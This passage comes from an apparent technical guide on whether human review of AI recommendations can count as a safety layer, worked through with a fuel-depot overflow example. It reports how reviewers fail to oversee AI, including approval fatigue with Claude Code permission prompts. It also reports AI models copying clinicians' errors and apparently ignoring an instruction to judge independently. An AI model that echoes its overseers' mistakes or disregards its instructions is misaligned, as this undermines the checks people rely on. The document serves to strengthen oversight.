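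That caution also makes the reviewer miss more dangerous quantities. Suppose the reviewer becomes reluctant enough to object to only 1% of the safe quantities, but can still tell safe from dangerous equally well. Under the standard model of signal detection, which Berger and colleagues also use, the share of dangerous quantities caught falls from 44% to about 12%, so the PFD rises from 0.56 to 0.88.

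*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that isolate the effect of rarity, because no AI gave advice. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

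Majority votes by groups of seven missed even more of the cancerous cells than individuals did. The rarity of these cells made all the reviewers tend to expect nothing to be wrong. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. The depot could avoid this problem with majority votes by letting any one reviewer stop a transfer, but its reviewers would still share the tendency to expect nothing to be wrong.

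Expecting few errors can make a reviewer check less, even without boredom or fatigue. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked 40 financial drafts under two sets of instructions. The true error rate was 30% both times, but in one set the researchers told the model it was 3%. With the false rate, it looked up about seven fewer figures on average and let 22.5% of the errors through, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but a supplier's claim that its AI is "99.5% accurate" could have a similar effect on an operator.

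#### When a better AI still lowers the risk

A more accurate AI can make its reviewer worse at catching errors, because the errors are rarer. The overall risk may still fall, since there are fewer errors to catch. The table shows this for the depot, using made-up figures for the reviewer's decline.

| AI and reviewer | Dangerous quantities a year | PFD | Quantities past the reviewer a year | Accidents a year |
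|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Five times fewer errors, reviewer unchanged | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Five times fewer errors, reviewer somewhat worse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Five times fewer errors, reviewer much worse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Five times fewer errors, reviewer hardly checking | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.00016 |
| Twenty times fewer errors, reviewer approves everything | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

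The risk falls as long as the AI's error rate drops by a larger factor than the reviewer's PFD rises. A PFD cannot exceed 1, so a reviewer who starts at 0.1 can get at most ten times worse. An AI that makes less than a tenth as many dangerous errors therefore lowers the risk even if the reviewer stops checking, although the review then deserves no credit as a protection layer.

If the improvement is smaller, the analyst has to measure the reviewer again. In the third row of the table, an analyst who kept the old PFD of 0.1 would calculate 0.00002 accidents a year, a third of the true figure.

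The rule applies to all dangerous recommendations together, including those that a better model doesn't prevent. In the earlier example, a new version of the AI cut the depot's dangerous quantities only from 1 to 0.46 a year, because 0.4 of them came from false data, such as a stuck gauge's readings, and the new version didn't reduce those. Suppose the reviewer dips the tank and at first misses 10% of all dangerous quantities, so 0.1 a year get through. If the reviewer comes to trust the new version, starts skipping the dip and misses 30%, about 0.14 a year get through, more than before.

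## Checking that the reviewer can detect, decide and act in time

An operator who is willing to doubt the AI must also know which error to look for, have time to find it and be able to keep the pump off. If any of these is missing, the review fails the specificity or dependability test, even if it is fully independent of the AI.

### Naming the error

Suppose the depot's procedure tells the operator to "look over" each quantity before pumping. An operator who glances at 500 cubic metres, thinks it an ordinary delivery and signs has followed the procedure. The instruction fails the specificity test because nobody designed it to stop a particular event. The right-hand column below shows what a more specific review could look like.

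| Part of the review | "Look over the output" | A specific review |
|---|---|---|
| Error to catch | Anything that seems wrong | More petrol than the tank has room for |
| Evidence to compare | Whatever is on the AI's screen | A dip taken since the last transfer |
| Limit for refusing | The operator's judgement | Any quantity above the measured free space minus 50 cubic metres |
| Action | Raise a concern | Leave the pump off and call the shift supervisor |

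If the dip shows room for 300 cubic metres, the operator must refuse anything over 250, even 280, which would fit, because the dip may be slightly wrong. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, use a similar margin for people who respond to alarms. They set an "action limit" short of the point of harm, so that the operator still has time to respond, and they require a written troubleshooting guide for each response. Their quickest way to justify a PFD of 0.1 is expert judgement alone, but they allow this only if the response has explicit criteria and instructions.

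*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people overseeing an AI coding agent, illustrates the weakness of a generic check. Participants used the agent to write short Python functions. Some functions had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail, while others had a silent defect, such as a wrong result for an unusual input, and passed. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) summarise what appears to be the same experiment. They report that the 36 participants were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. At the depot, a generic check might confirm that the quantity is in the right units and below the tank's total capacity, and the dangerous 500 would pass on both counts.

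Reviewers can have the right evidence in view and still fail to act on it. Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study looked at AI agents rather than people, and an AI model did the analysis, but the officers of the *Royal Majesty* ignored contradictory evidence in much the same way. If a procedure names the dip as the evidence, the reviewer is less likely to overlook it.

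A specific review also covers fewer kinds of error. Catching a recommendation for the wrong tank, for instance, requires a separate check against the delivery order, which takes more of the operator's time.

### The time test

For a person who responds to an alarm, the analyst compares the time the response needs with the time available. The process safety time is how long the process takes to reach harm if nobody intervenes. The maximum allowable response time is the part of it that the operator may use. Bridges and colleagues usually want this to be at most half the process safety time. They also want it to be longer than 10 minutes if the operator has to investigate out in the plant, or longer than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room. The response passes if:

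Detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

Detection time runs until a person notices the problem. If an operator would notice it only on rounds made every four hours, the analyst has to allow at least four hours. Decision time is the time needed to work out what to do. Bridges and colleagues set it at 5 minutes for a simple process that needs little diagnosis and 10 minutes for a complex one. Both figures assume an unambiguous cue, staff who are always near the alarm, and a guide to follow. The 10-minute figure comes from Swain's 1983 work on nuclear control rooms, which suggested that operators had a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly in that time and 99% in 40 minutes. Action time covers every step of the response, and a site can estimate it or measure it in drills.

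The depot normally passes this test because nothing flows until the operator approves, however long the dip takes. It can fail if the depot is running late and starts the pump while the operator is still checking. At 10 cubic metres a minute, a tank with room for 300 will overflow in 30 minutes, so the response may take at most half that time, 15 minutes. If the dip takes 8 minutes, the decision 5 and stopping the pump 1, the response takes 14 minutes and just passes. If the operator sets out five minutes late, it takes 19 and fails. The operator would probably still stop the pump before the tank overflowed, but the analyst could not claim credit for it.

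Software that treats silence as approval causes the same problem. If the pump starts automatically 10 minutes after the AI makes its recommendation, an operator who needs 14 minutes can't stop it from starting.

Forecasting software can give people more time, though perhaps less than it appears to. The tool at the Port Arthur refinery warned operators an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. If they had to fix the problem before the alarm sounded, a 10-minute decision would leave them two minutes to notice the warning and act. Some warnings must have come less than 12 minutes ahead. The deadline for preventing an accident may be later than the alarm, but the analyst would have to work it out from the process.

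### Problems nobody has seen before

Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a fault that is new to the operator and needs diagnosis. They mark this case "Beyond LOPA" in their table and rule out the operator's response as a protection layer. Nobody can write a guide for such a fault or practise the response in advance, so the analyst has little basis for a PFD, even though the operator may well solve the problem.

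The rule is awkward for AI advisors because operators might most want advice on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a valve jams during a delivery and the AI recommends dividing the remaining petrol among three tanks, in an order that no operator has tried. To judge whether the plan is sound, the operator would have to diagnose the fault and work out the consequences of each step. That kind of review gets no credit in a LOPA, however experienced the operator is.

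But an operator can prevent an overflow without understanding the whole plan. The operator can dip each tank and refuse any step that would fill a tank past its limit, a familiar task even when the plan is strange. The review could therefore still earn credit in the overflow scenario if there is time for three dips. It would earn none for a danger with no written limit. For example, if the plan sent petrol through a pipe that maintenance staff had opened that morning, checking the tank levels would not reveal the open pipe.

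A site that wants to use AI on novel problems therefore needs to know which dangers it can set limits for in advance. For these, an automatic trip may do better than a person, since checking a limit doesn't require understanding the plan. For the rest, the analyst has to use a more detailed method than LOPA or assume that the review will fail.

### Adjusting an error rate for working conditions

A reviewer may pass the time test on a quiet day but fail it on a busy one. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task under particular working conditions. Bridges and colleagues use a version based on SPAR-H, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They start from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiply it by a factor for practice and by one for each condition that helps or hinders the person. The table gives some of their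 multipliers.

| Factor | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Too little to complete the task | Failure is certain |
| Time | About two thirds of what the task should take | 10 |
| Stress | High, for example from time pressure | 2 |
| Complexity | Boring task needing full attention for over 45 minutes | 5 |
| Complexity | Obvious diagnosis | 0.2 |
| Experience | Low for the task, or poor training | 10 |
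| Procedures | Task or steps missing | 8 |
| Interface | Calculation done in the head | 10 |
| Fatigue | Slight, as on shifts of more than 8 hours | 2 |
| Fatigue | Moderate, as on 12-hour shifts | 5 |

If *N* is the number of times a year the operator practises the response, in drills or in earnest, the practice factor is:

(250 / *N*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*N* / 1000)²

Practising once a year gives a factor of about 27.5 and an error probability of 0.0008 × 27.5, or 0.022.

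Suppose the depot's reviewer practises refusing a dangerous quantity once a year and works ten-hour shifts. The reviewer also approves tanker loadings and maintenance permits, and one morning 60 requests are waiting. Each should take 15 minutes, but the shift has only enough time for 10 minutes each. That is two thirds of the expected time, and the queue also causes stress. With every other factor at 1, which flatters most sites:

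Ordinary day: 0.022 × 2 (fatigue) = 0.044

Long queue: 0.022 × 2 (fatigue) × 10 (time) × 2 (stress) = 0.88

Bridges and colleagues allow no credit if the PFD is above 0.1, so the reviewer would earn credit on an ordinary day but not when there is a queue. With a PFD of 0.88, the depot's accident frequency would be 0.00088 a year, almost nine times the target. Even if an analyst dropped the stress multiplier to avoid possibly counting time and stress as separate problems when they are the same one, the PFD would be 0.44, still far above the limit.

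The choice of *N* matters more. The operator reviews 200 quantities a year, but 199 of those reviews should end in approval. They give the operator practice in dipping the tank and signing the form, but almost none in refusing. Bridges and colleagues count responses to the same alarm, or a very similar one, so ordinary approvals should not count. If all 200 reviews counted, the practice factor would fall to about 1.16, the result with the queue would be 0.037, and the reviewer would pass.

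These results look more exact than they are. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's main documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, a gap it was written to fill. Bridges and colleagues then modified the list using their own data. Their version is for people responding to an alarm or another call for action. The depot's reviewer gets no such prompt, so even 0.044 may be too low. The calculation is more useful for finding what to fix. For example, an operator who subtracts the tank level in their head has ten times the error probability of one with a good form or calculator.

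### When approval takes seconds

A queue also makes it harder to refuse a quantity. Refusing may mean a second dip, an argument with the supervisor and a penalty for delaying a pipeline, when approving takes only a signature. So that the review doesn't depend on someone repeatedly choosing the harder option, the operator needs written authority to hold a transfer without asking anyone first, and managers must not count the delay against the operator.

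At the health insurer Cigna, checking a denial took doctors far more effort than signing it. Cigna's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and marked mismatches for denial. The list was fixed, so this was not AI in the modern sense, but company doctors had to sign the denials. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

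One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called the claim that doctors rejected cases without examining them "incorrect". ProPublica did not report how many of the denials were wrong, so we can't calculate a PFD from its figures. But a doctor who never opens the patient's file cannot catch errors that only the file would reveal, so the PFD for those errors is 1.

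Longer reviews can also be too short. A later report on Cigna, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes a four-minute target for deciding whether to authorise an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors told a colleague that they could not do the job well in that time. In the time test, the analyst works out how long the review takes and then checks whether that much time is available. A target set for speed wrongly reverses this order by fixing the time first and requiring the review to fit it.

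#### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, an AI agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users accepted 97%.

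Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that the review is failing. To measure what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, which gives a PFD of 0.86 and a credit of less than 1.2. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

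Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files or projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116. If people kept clicking through prompts in the same way after the automatic check, they would stop only about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed.

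Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses the prompts. At the depot, skipped reviews would limit the credit in the same way as dangerous cases that the AI never sends for review.

Users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That is plausible, but users may also reject a safe plan because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Carefully reviewing a few important changes is a different task from answering a hundred prompts, so this recommendation is consistent with its results.

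The depot's reviewer sees fewer than one quantity a day, which is closer to reviewing plans than to reviewing prompts. The advantage of this low volume disappears if the quantity arrives among 60 other requests and looks just like them.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill

An operator with enough time and authority must still be able to work out the free space without the AI. Bridges (2017) argued in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that operators must practise a response until it is second nature, because they will often have no time to read the procedure. An operator who mostly approves the AI's quantities gets little practice at calculating them.

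The best direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

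A larger study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers withdrew it. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its withdrawal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

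The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the study cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The conditions also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps skill declines while people alternate between working with and without AI, and recovers once they have to work without it.

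If the Polish result is real and the patients were similar, the doctors' chance of detecting an adenoma fell by about a fifth. With the same proportional loss, a depot reviewer who used to catch 90% of dangerous quantities would catch about 71%, and the PFD would rise from 0.1 to 0.29. Subtracting a tank level is much easier than spotting a polyp, so the reviewer's detection rate may fall less, but no study of operators has established whether it would.

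A different concern is that new operators may never learn the skill. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% with it. After the researchers removed the AI, the rate was 36.3%, but almost none of the gain remained once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The result is uncertain because some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, but it suggests that a depot should not expect new operators to learn to calculate quantities by approving the AI's calculations.

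## Changing the review so that it fails separately

Many of the weaknesses described so far come from how the depot arranges the review. The operator relies on the same gauge as the AI advisor, sees the AI's quantity before working anything out, and only has to sign. The depot can change all three without replacing the operator or the AI, but some changes help far more than others.

Suppose 40% of the dangerous quantities come from false data that the reviewer also uses. Working alone, the reviewer would miss 10% of the others, and after seeing the AI's answer gives way on 20% of those they would have caught. Then:

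Reviewer's PFD = 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.57

The credit is 1.8, and the accident frequency is 0.00057 a year, almost six times the target.

### Recording a judgement first

The easiest change is to hide the AI's quantity until the operator has written down the largest quantity the tank can safely take. This doesn't require the operator to repeat the AI's whole job. An operator who has written 250 before the screen shows 500 has read the dip without knowing the AI's figure, and has their own answer to defend.

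*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a test of this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the flags. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

An analyst needs the results for cases where the AI was wrong. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the group that saw the flags at once accepted 38% of the AI's errors, and the group that judged first accepted 34%. With so few participants, that difference could easily be chance. The group that judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which it disagreed with the AI, so most of the errors it accepted were probably ones it had already made alone, which judging first cannot prevent.

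Other people defer to the AI more often. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people abandoned 20% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong feedback given after a first answer lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students.

People may also compromise between their own estimate and the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their unaided assessment and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. If the operator finds that a tank has room for 300 cubic metres and the AI recommends pumping 500, a compromise of 400 will overflow it. The procedure should therefore make the lower figure binding until somebody takes a new measurement.

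### Keeping the AI independent of the reviewer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI answers first, using 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

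Given this result, a hospital that wants the best average diagnosis may reasonably show the AI's answer before doctors judge the case. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so following its lead usually helped them. But an order that improves the average can still let more of the AI's errors through. The researchers planted no errors, so the scores can't be used to calculate a PFD.

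Having the doctor judge first protected the doctor's independence but not the model's. In this trial's post hoc analysis of 58 cases, mentioned earlier, Everett and colleagues found that the model repeated all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when it answered second, and in one of 29 (3%) when it answered first. The doctors had pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes an instruction telling the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's input, but the model apparently did not follow it.

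A copied answer is dangerous because it looks like confirmation. If the depot's operator wrongly calculates 500 cubic metres of free space, tells the AI, and gets 500 back, the two figures match, so nobody investigates.

More recent models vary widely in how much they copy a clinician's reasoning. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Adding a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made the models include that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate did not fall at its highest reasoning setting.

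The clinician's notes also contained harmful next steps, some of which doctors rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at that setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%.

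A simpler remedy is for the depot's software to store the AI's quantity before the operator enters anything, keep the operator's figure from the AI, and compare the two by subtraction. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes a similar arrangement, as an untested idea, in which the doctor and the AI both record their judgements before either sees the other's.

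### When making people think fails

Recording a figure first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step designed to interrupt a quick judgement and make a person reason. Other forms include an enforced delay, a checklist, and a question about why the AI might be wrong. The best-known evidence in favour is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people in which such steps reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the benefit at a site could depend on who is on shift.

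Forcing also has drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that it made people accept less of the AI's correct advice too. That matters little at the depot, where refusing a safe quantity only causes a delay. Irritation may matter more, because annoyed operators look for shortcuts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

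In several trials, cognitive forcing did not work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half of the participants had to complete a checklist that asked whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. They got 2.8 cases right on average, and the others got 3.1. Doctors in separate interviews liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful.

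The trial had only 76 usable participants, less than half the number planned, and about three quarters of those who started dropped out, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the checklist group did not take significantly longer over the cases, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had clicked through the checklist. Amoei and colleagues cite another failure, a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues among medical students.

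*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people whose AI chatbot was steering them towards poor choices, such as a lower-rated, more expensive hotel. Without a warning, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared at the relevant moment and could be dismissed reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without a warning. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to correct the effects of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

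If the chatbot's suggestions counted as dangerous recommendations, the successful warning would have raised the credit from 1.4 to 1.9. The warning also needed a second AI model to detect the steering, and that model's errors would become part of the review.

These failures may all have happened because a pause, a checklist or a written reply gives people no new facts. An operator who thinks for another five minutes about the reading from a stuck gauge will still calculate 600 cubic metres of free space, perhaps with more confidence.

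### New evidence and a definite comparison

A separate measurement removes the dependence on false data. If the depot's reviewer dips the tank instead of relying on the stuck gauge, the PFD in the opening example falls from 0.57 to 0.28. If the reviewer recorded a judgement first but still used the gauge, the PFD would fall only to 0.49, even if the reviewer then deferred to the AI on just 5% of the remaining errors. For errors involving the wrong tank, the equivalent of dipping is checking the original delivery order.

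At eight minutes each, 200 dips take about 27 hours a year, a modest amount of time for halving the PFD. The dip can still fail as a safeguard if the operator skips it or records the gauge reading as the dip result.

The specific comparison described earlier stops the reviewer from passing a quantity just because it looks ordinary. The depot can build this comparison into a form. The operator enters the dip and its time, and the form calculates the limit and shows whether the AI's quantity fits. This removes the mental arithmetic and leaves a record that an auditor can check.

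Hospital evidence suggests keeping such a form short, though a short form will cover fewer errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the required double-check. The most common was the dose, which 48% checked, and fewer than 30% completed any of the others. A check is harder to skip when the form requires an entry that reviewers can produce only by doing the check, rather than a tick in a box.

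### A blind second person

When a clinician and the AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the case to an independent second clinician, because siding with either one would undermine the independence the hospital had measured. At the depot, a colleague would receive the tank number and the delivery order, dip the tank, and record a figure before seeing the operator's or the AI's. This removes the pressure on the operator to give way.

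Double-checking of medicines is the longest-running test of whether a second person helps, but the second check is seldom blind. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer or could infer it, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

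Comparisons that do not separate blind from disclosed checks are harder to interpret. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that replaced two-person checks with one-person checks for certain medicines. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, against five in the same months of the previous year. The hospital counted so few errors, and only those staff reported, that it could not have detected even a large difference. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reported a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two people make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

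An analyst therefore has good reason not to give credit for a second person who knows the first answer. Hospitals carry out blind checks so rarely that the hospital evidence neither supports nor rules out a benefit from them. The case for blind checks is based mainly on the reasoning about dependence, and a depot that introduces one will have to collect its own results.

#### What the second person can and cannot add

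A blind second check that happens only when the operator and the AI disagree cannot catch an error they agree on. If the operator would independently miss 10% of the dangerous quantities, those never reach the second checker, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) cannot fall below 0.1.

The colleague can even increase the PFD. Suppose the colleague's figure settles every dispute, and it wrongly supports the AI in 10% of the cases where the operator was right to object. The PFD is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 0.19, compared with 0.1 if the operator's objection had simply stopped the transfer. The colleague should therefore investigate a hold, and release it only after finding out why the operator's figure was too low.

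If no one investigates the operator's objections, they may not stay binding for long. If the operator wrongly objects to 10% of the safe quantities, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with correct ratings, there will be about 20 unnecessary holds a year, and managers may start to overrule them. Having a colleague check only the disputed quantities takes about 21 extra dips a year, instead of 200 for checking them all. Errors would also be less rare among the quantities the colleague checks, since about one in 23 disputed quantities would be dangerous, compared with one in 200 overall.

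### Explanations and confidence signals

Suppliers often offer explanations and confidence scores as aids to review. These are cheap for a site to add, but they don't by themselves make the review less dependent on the AI, because they come from the same AI and usually from the same data. An explanation can help when it points to something the reviewer can verify quickly, such as a highlighted date in a court file. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

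An arbitrary threshold in how an AI displays its confidence can change what reviewers report. The AI in *Who Goes First?* showed a confidence score for every finding and added a red triangle when the score reached 60%. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 48% of the findings with scores of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those with scores of 55% to 59%. The small difference in scores hardly justifies that gap, so the radiologists were probably reacting to the triangle. The gap was smaller among those who judged before seeing the AI's output, who reported 40% and 25%.

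A reassuring signal can also reduce checking. The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) spent less time on images that the AI had labelled green, although they knew it checked for only a limited number of signs. At the depot, a green light would be most dangerous when the gauge had stuck. A stuck gauge gives a steady, plausible reading, so the AI could assign high confidence to a quantity that would overflow the tank.

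The depot might do better to have the AI report facts without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Participants chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended an action, but when it only gave them a flag describing the situation, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI.

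For the tank, such a flag might read "level reading unchanged for six hours" instead of "pump 500". But people who can ignore a misleading flag can also ignore a useful one.

### Replacing part of the review with a fixed limit

Once the lower figure is binding, the operator mainly contributes a measurement, and a simple comparison determines which figure applies. A level sensor could also supply the measurement. A small controller would then keep the pump off whenever the requested quantity exceeded the free space minus the margin, regardless of what the AI recommended or the operator decided.

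Ghanem argues that fixed checks of this kind can restore independence for the faults they cover, because they do not share the learned behavior of the AI they check. A human reviewer may become complacent after two years without an error, but a fixed limit stays the same whatever the AI recommends. People still have to decide what the limit should be.

The site has to pay for the sensor and its maintenance, and the limit will refuse some transfers that would have been safe. The limit can also fail in ways that operators might have noticed. An engineer may enter the wrong tank capacity and make every later check wrong, or staff may disable the controller during maintenance and forget to restore it. If the limit uses the AI's gauge, a faulty reading will make it pass the same dangerous quantities as the AI. If it uses the trip's sensor, one fault can disable both the limit and the trip.

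To compare a limit with a review, let *c* be the share of dangerous recommendations that the limit covers, *f* its PFD on those, and *r* the reviewer's PFD on all of them. The limit is better if:

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *f* < *r*

A limit that covers 95% of the dangerous quantities with a PFD of 0.1 lets through the 5% it doesn't cover and a tenth of the rest, which is 14.5% in total. If the depot builds the limit to the functional safety standard and achieves a PFD of 0.01, it lets through about 6%. A limit that covers only 80% lets through at least 20%, however reliable its parts are.

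A site can also keep the reviewer for cases the limit does not cover. It must then measure the reviewer's PFD on those cases alone, because they may be much harder to catch, as they were for the testers of Claude Code.

### Which changes to make first

The table shows how the changes to the review add up at the depot. It assumes that an operator who records a figure before seeing the AI's will still defer to the AI on 5% of the errors they would have caught, which is the rate at which the veterinary radiologists deferred when they disagreed with the AI.

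| Review | PFD | Credit | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gauge, AI's quantity shown first | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.00057 |
| Shared gauge, operator's figure first | 0.49 | 2.1 | 0.00049 |
| Separate dip, AI's quantity shown first | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.00028 |
| Separate dip, operator's figure first | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.00015 |
| Separate dip, operator's figure first, lower figure binding | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0001 |

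Only the last version meets the target, with no margin. The 5% figure is also optimistic. If operators gave way as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, the fourth row would be no better than the third, and all further improvement would come from the binding rule.

The depot should therefore start by setting a fixed limit for each danger that can be written as one. For the remaining dangers, it should give the reviewer separate evidence, then require the reviewer to make a specific comparison before seeing the AI's answer. The lower figure should be binding. Next, the depot should add a second person who works blind, mainly to keep the lower-figure rule workable. It should add explanations and confidence signals last, and only if they direct the reviewer to something outside the AI that takes seconds to check.

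A fixed limit protects better than any review when it covers nearly all of the dangerous recommendations, uses a sensor that neither the AI nor another layer uses, and can block the action faster than a person could. Blocking the action must also be safe. Leaving a petrol pump off harms nobody, but a limit that stopped the cooling water to a hot reactor could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

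## Testing the reviewer and keeping the evidence

The depot's redesigned review has a calculated PFD of 0.1. The calculation assumes that an operator who dips the tank and works out the limit alone misses one dangerous quantity in ten, but nobody has checked whether the depot's operators do that well. Auditability, the last of the four tests for a protection layer, requires the depot to test this, keep the results, and repeat the test often enough to know whether the figure still holds.

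### Drills with a card and a time limit

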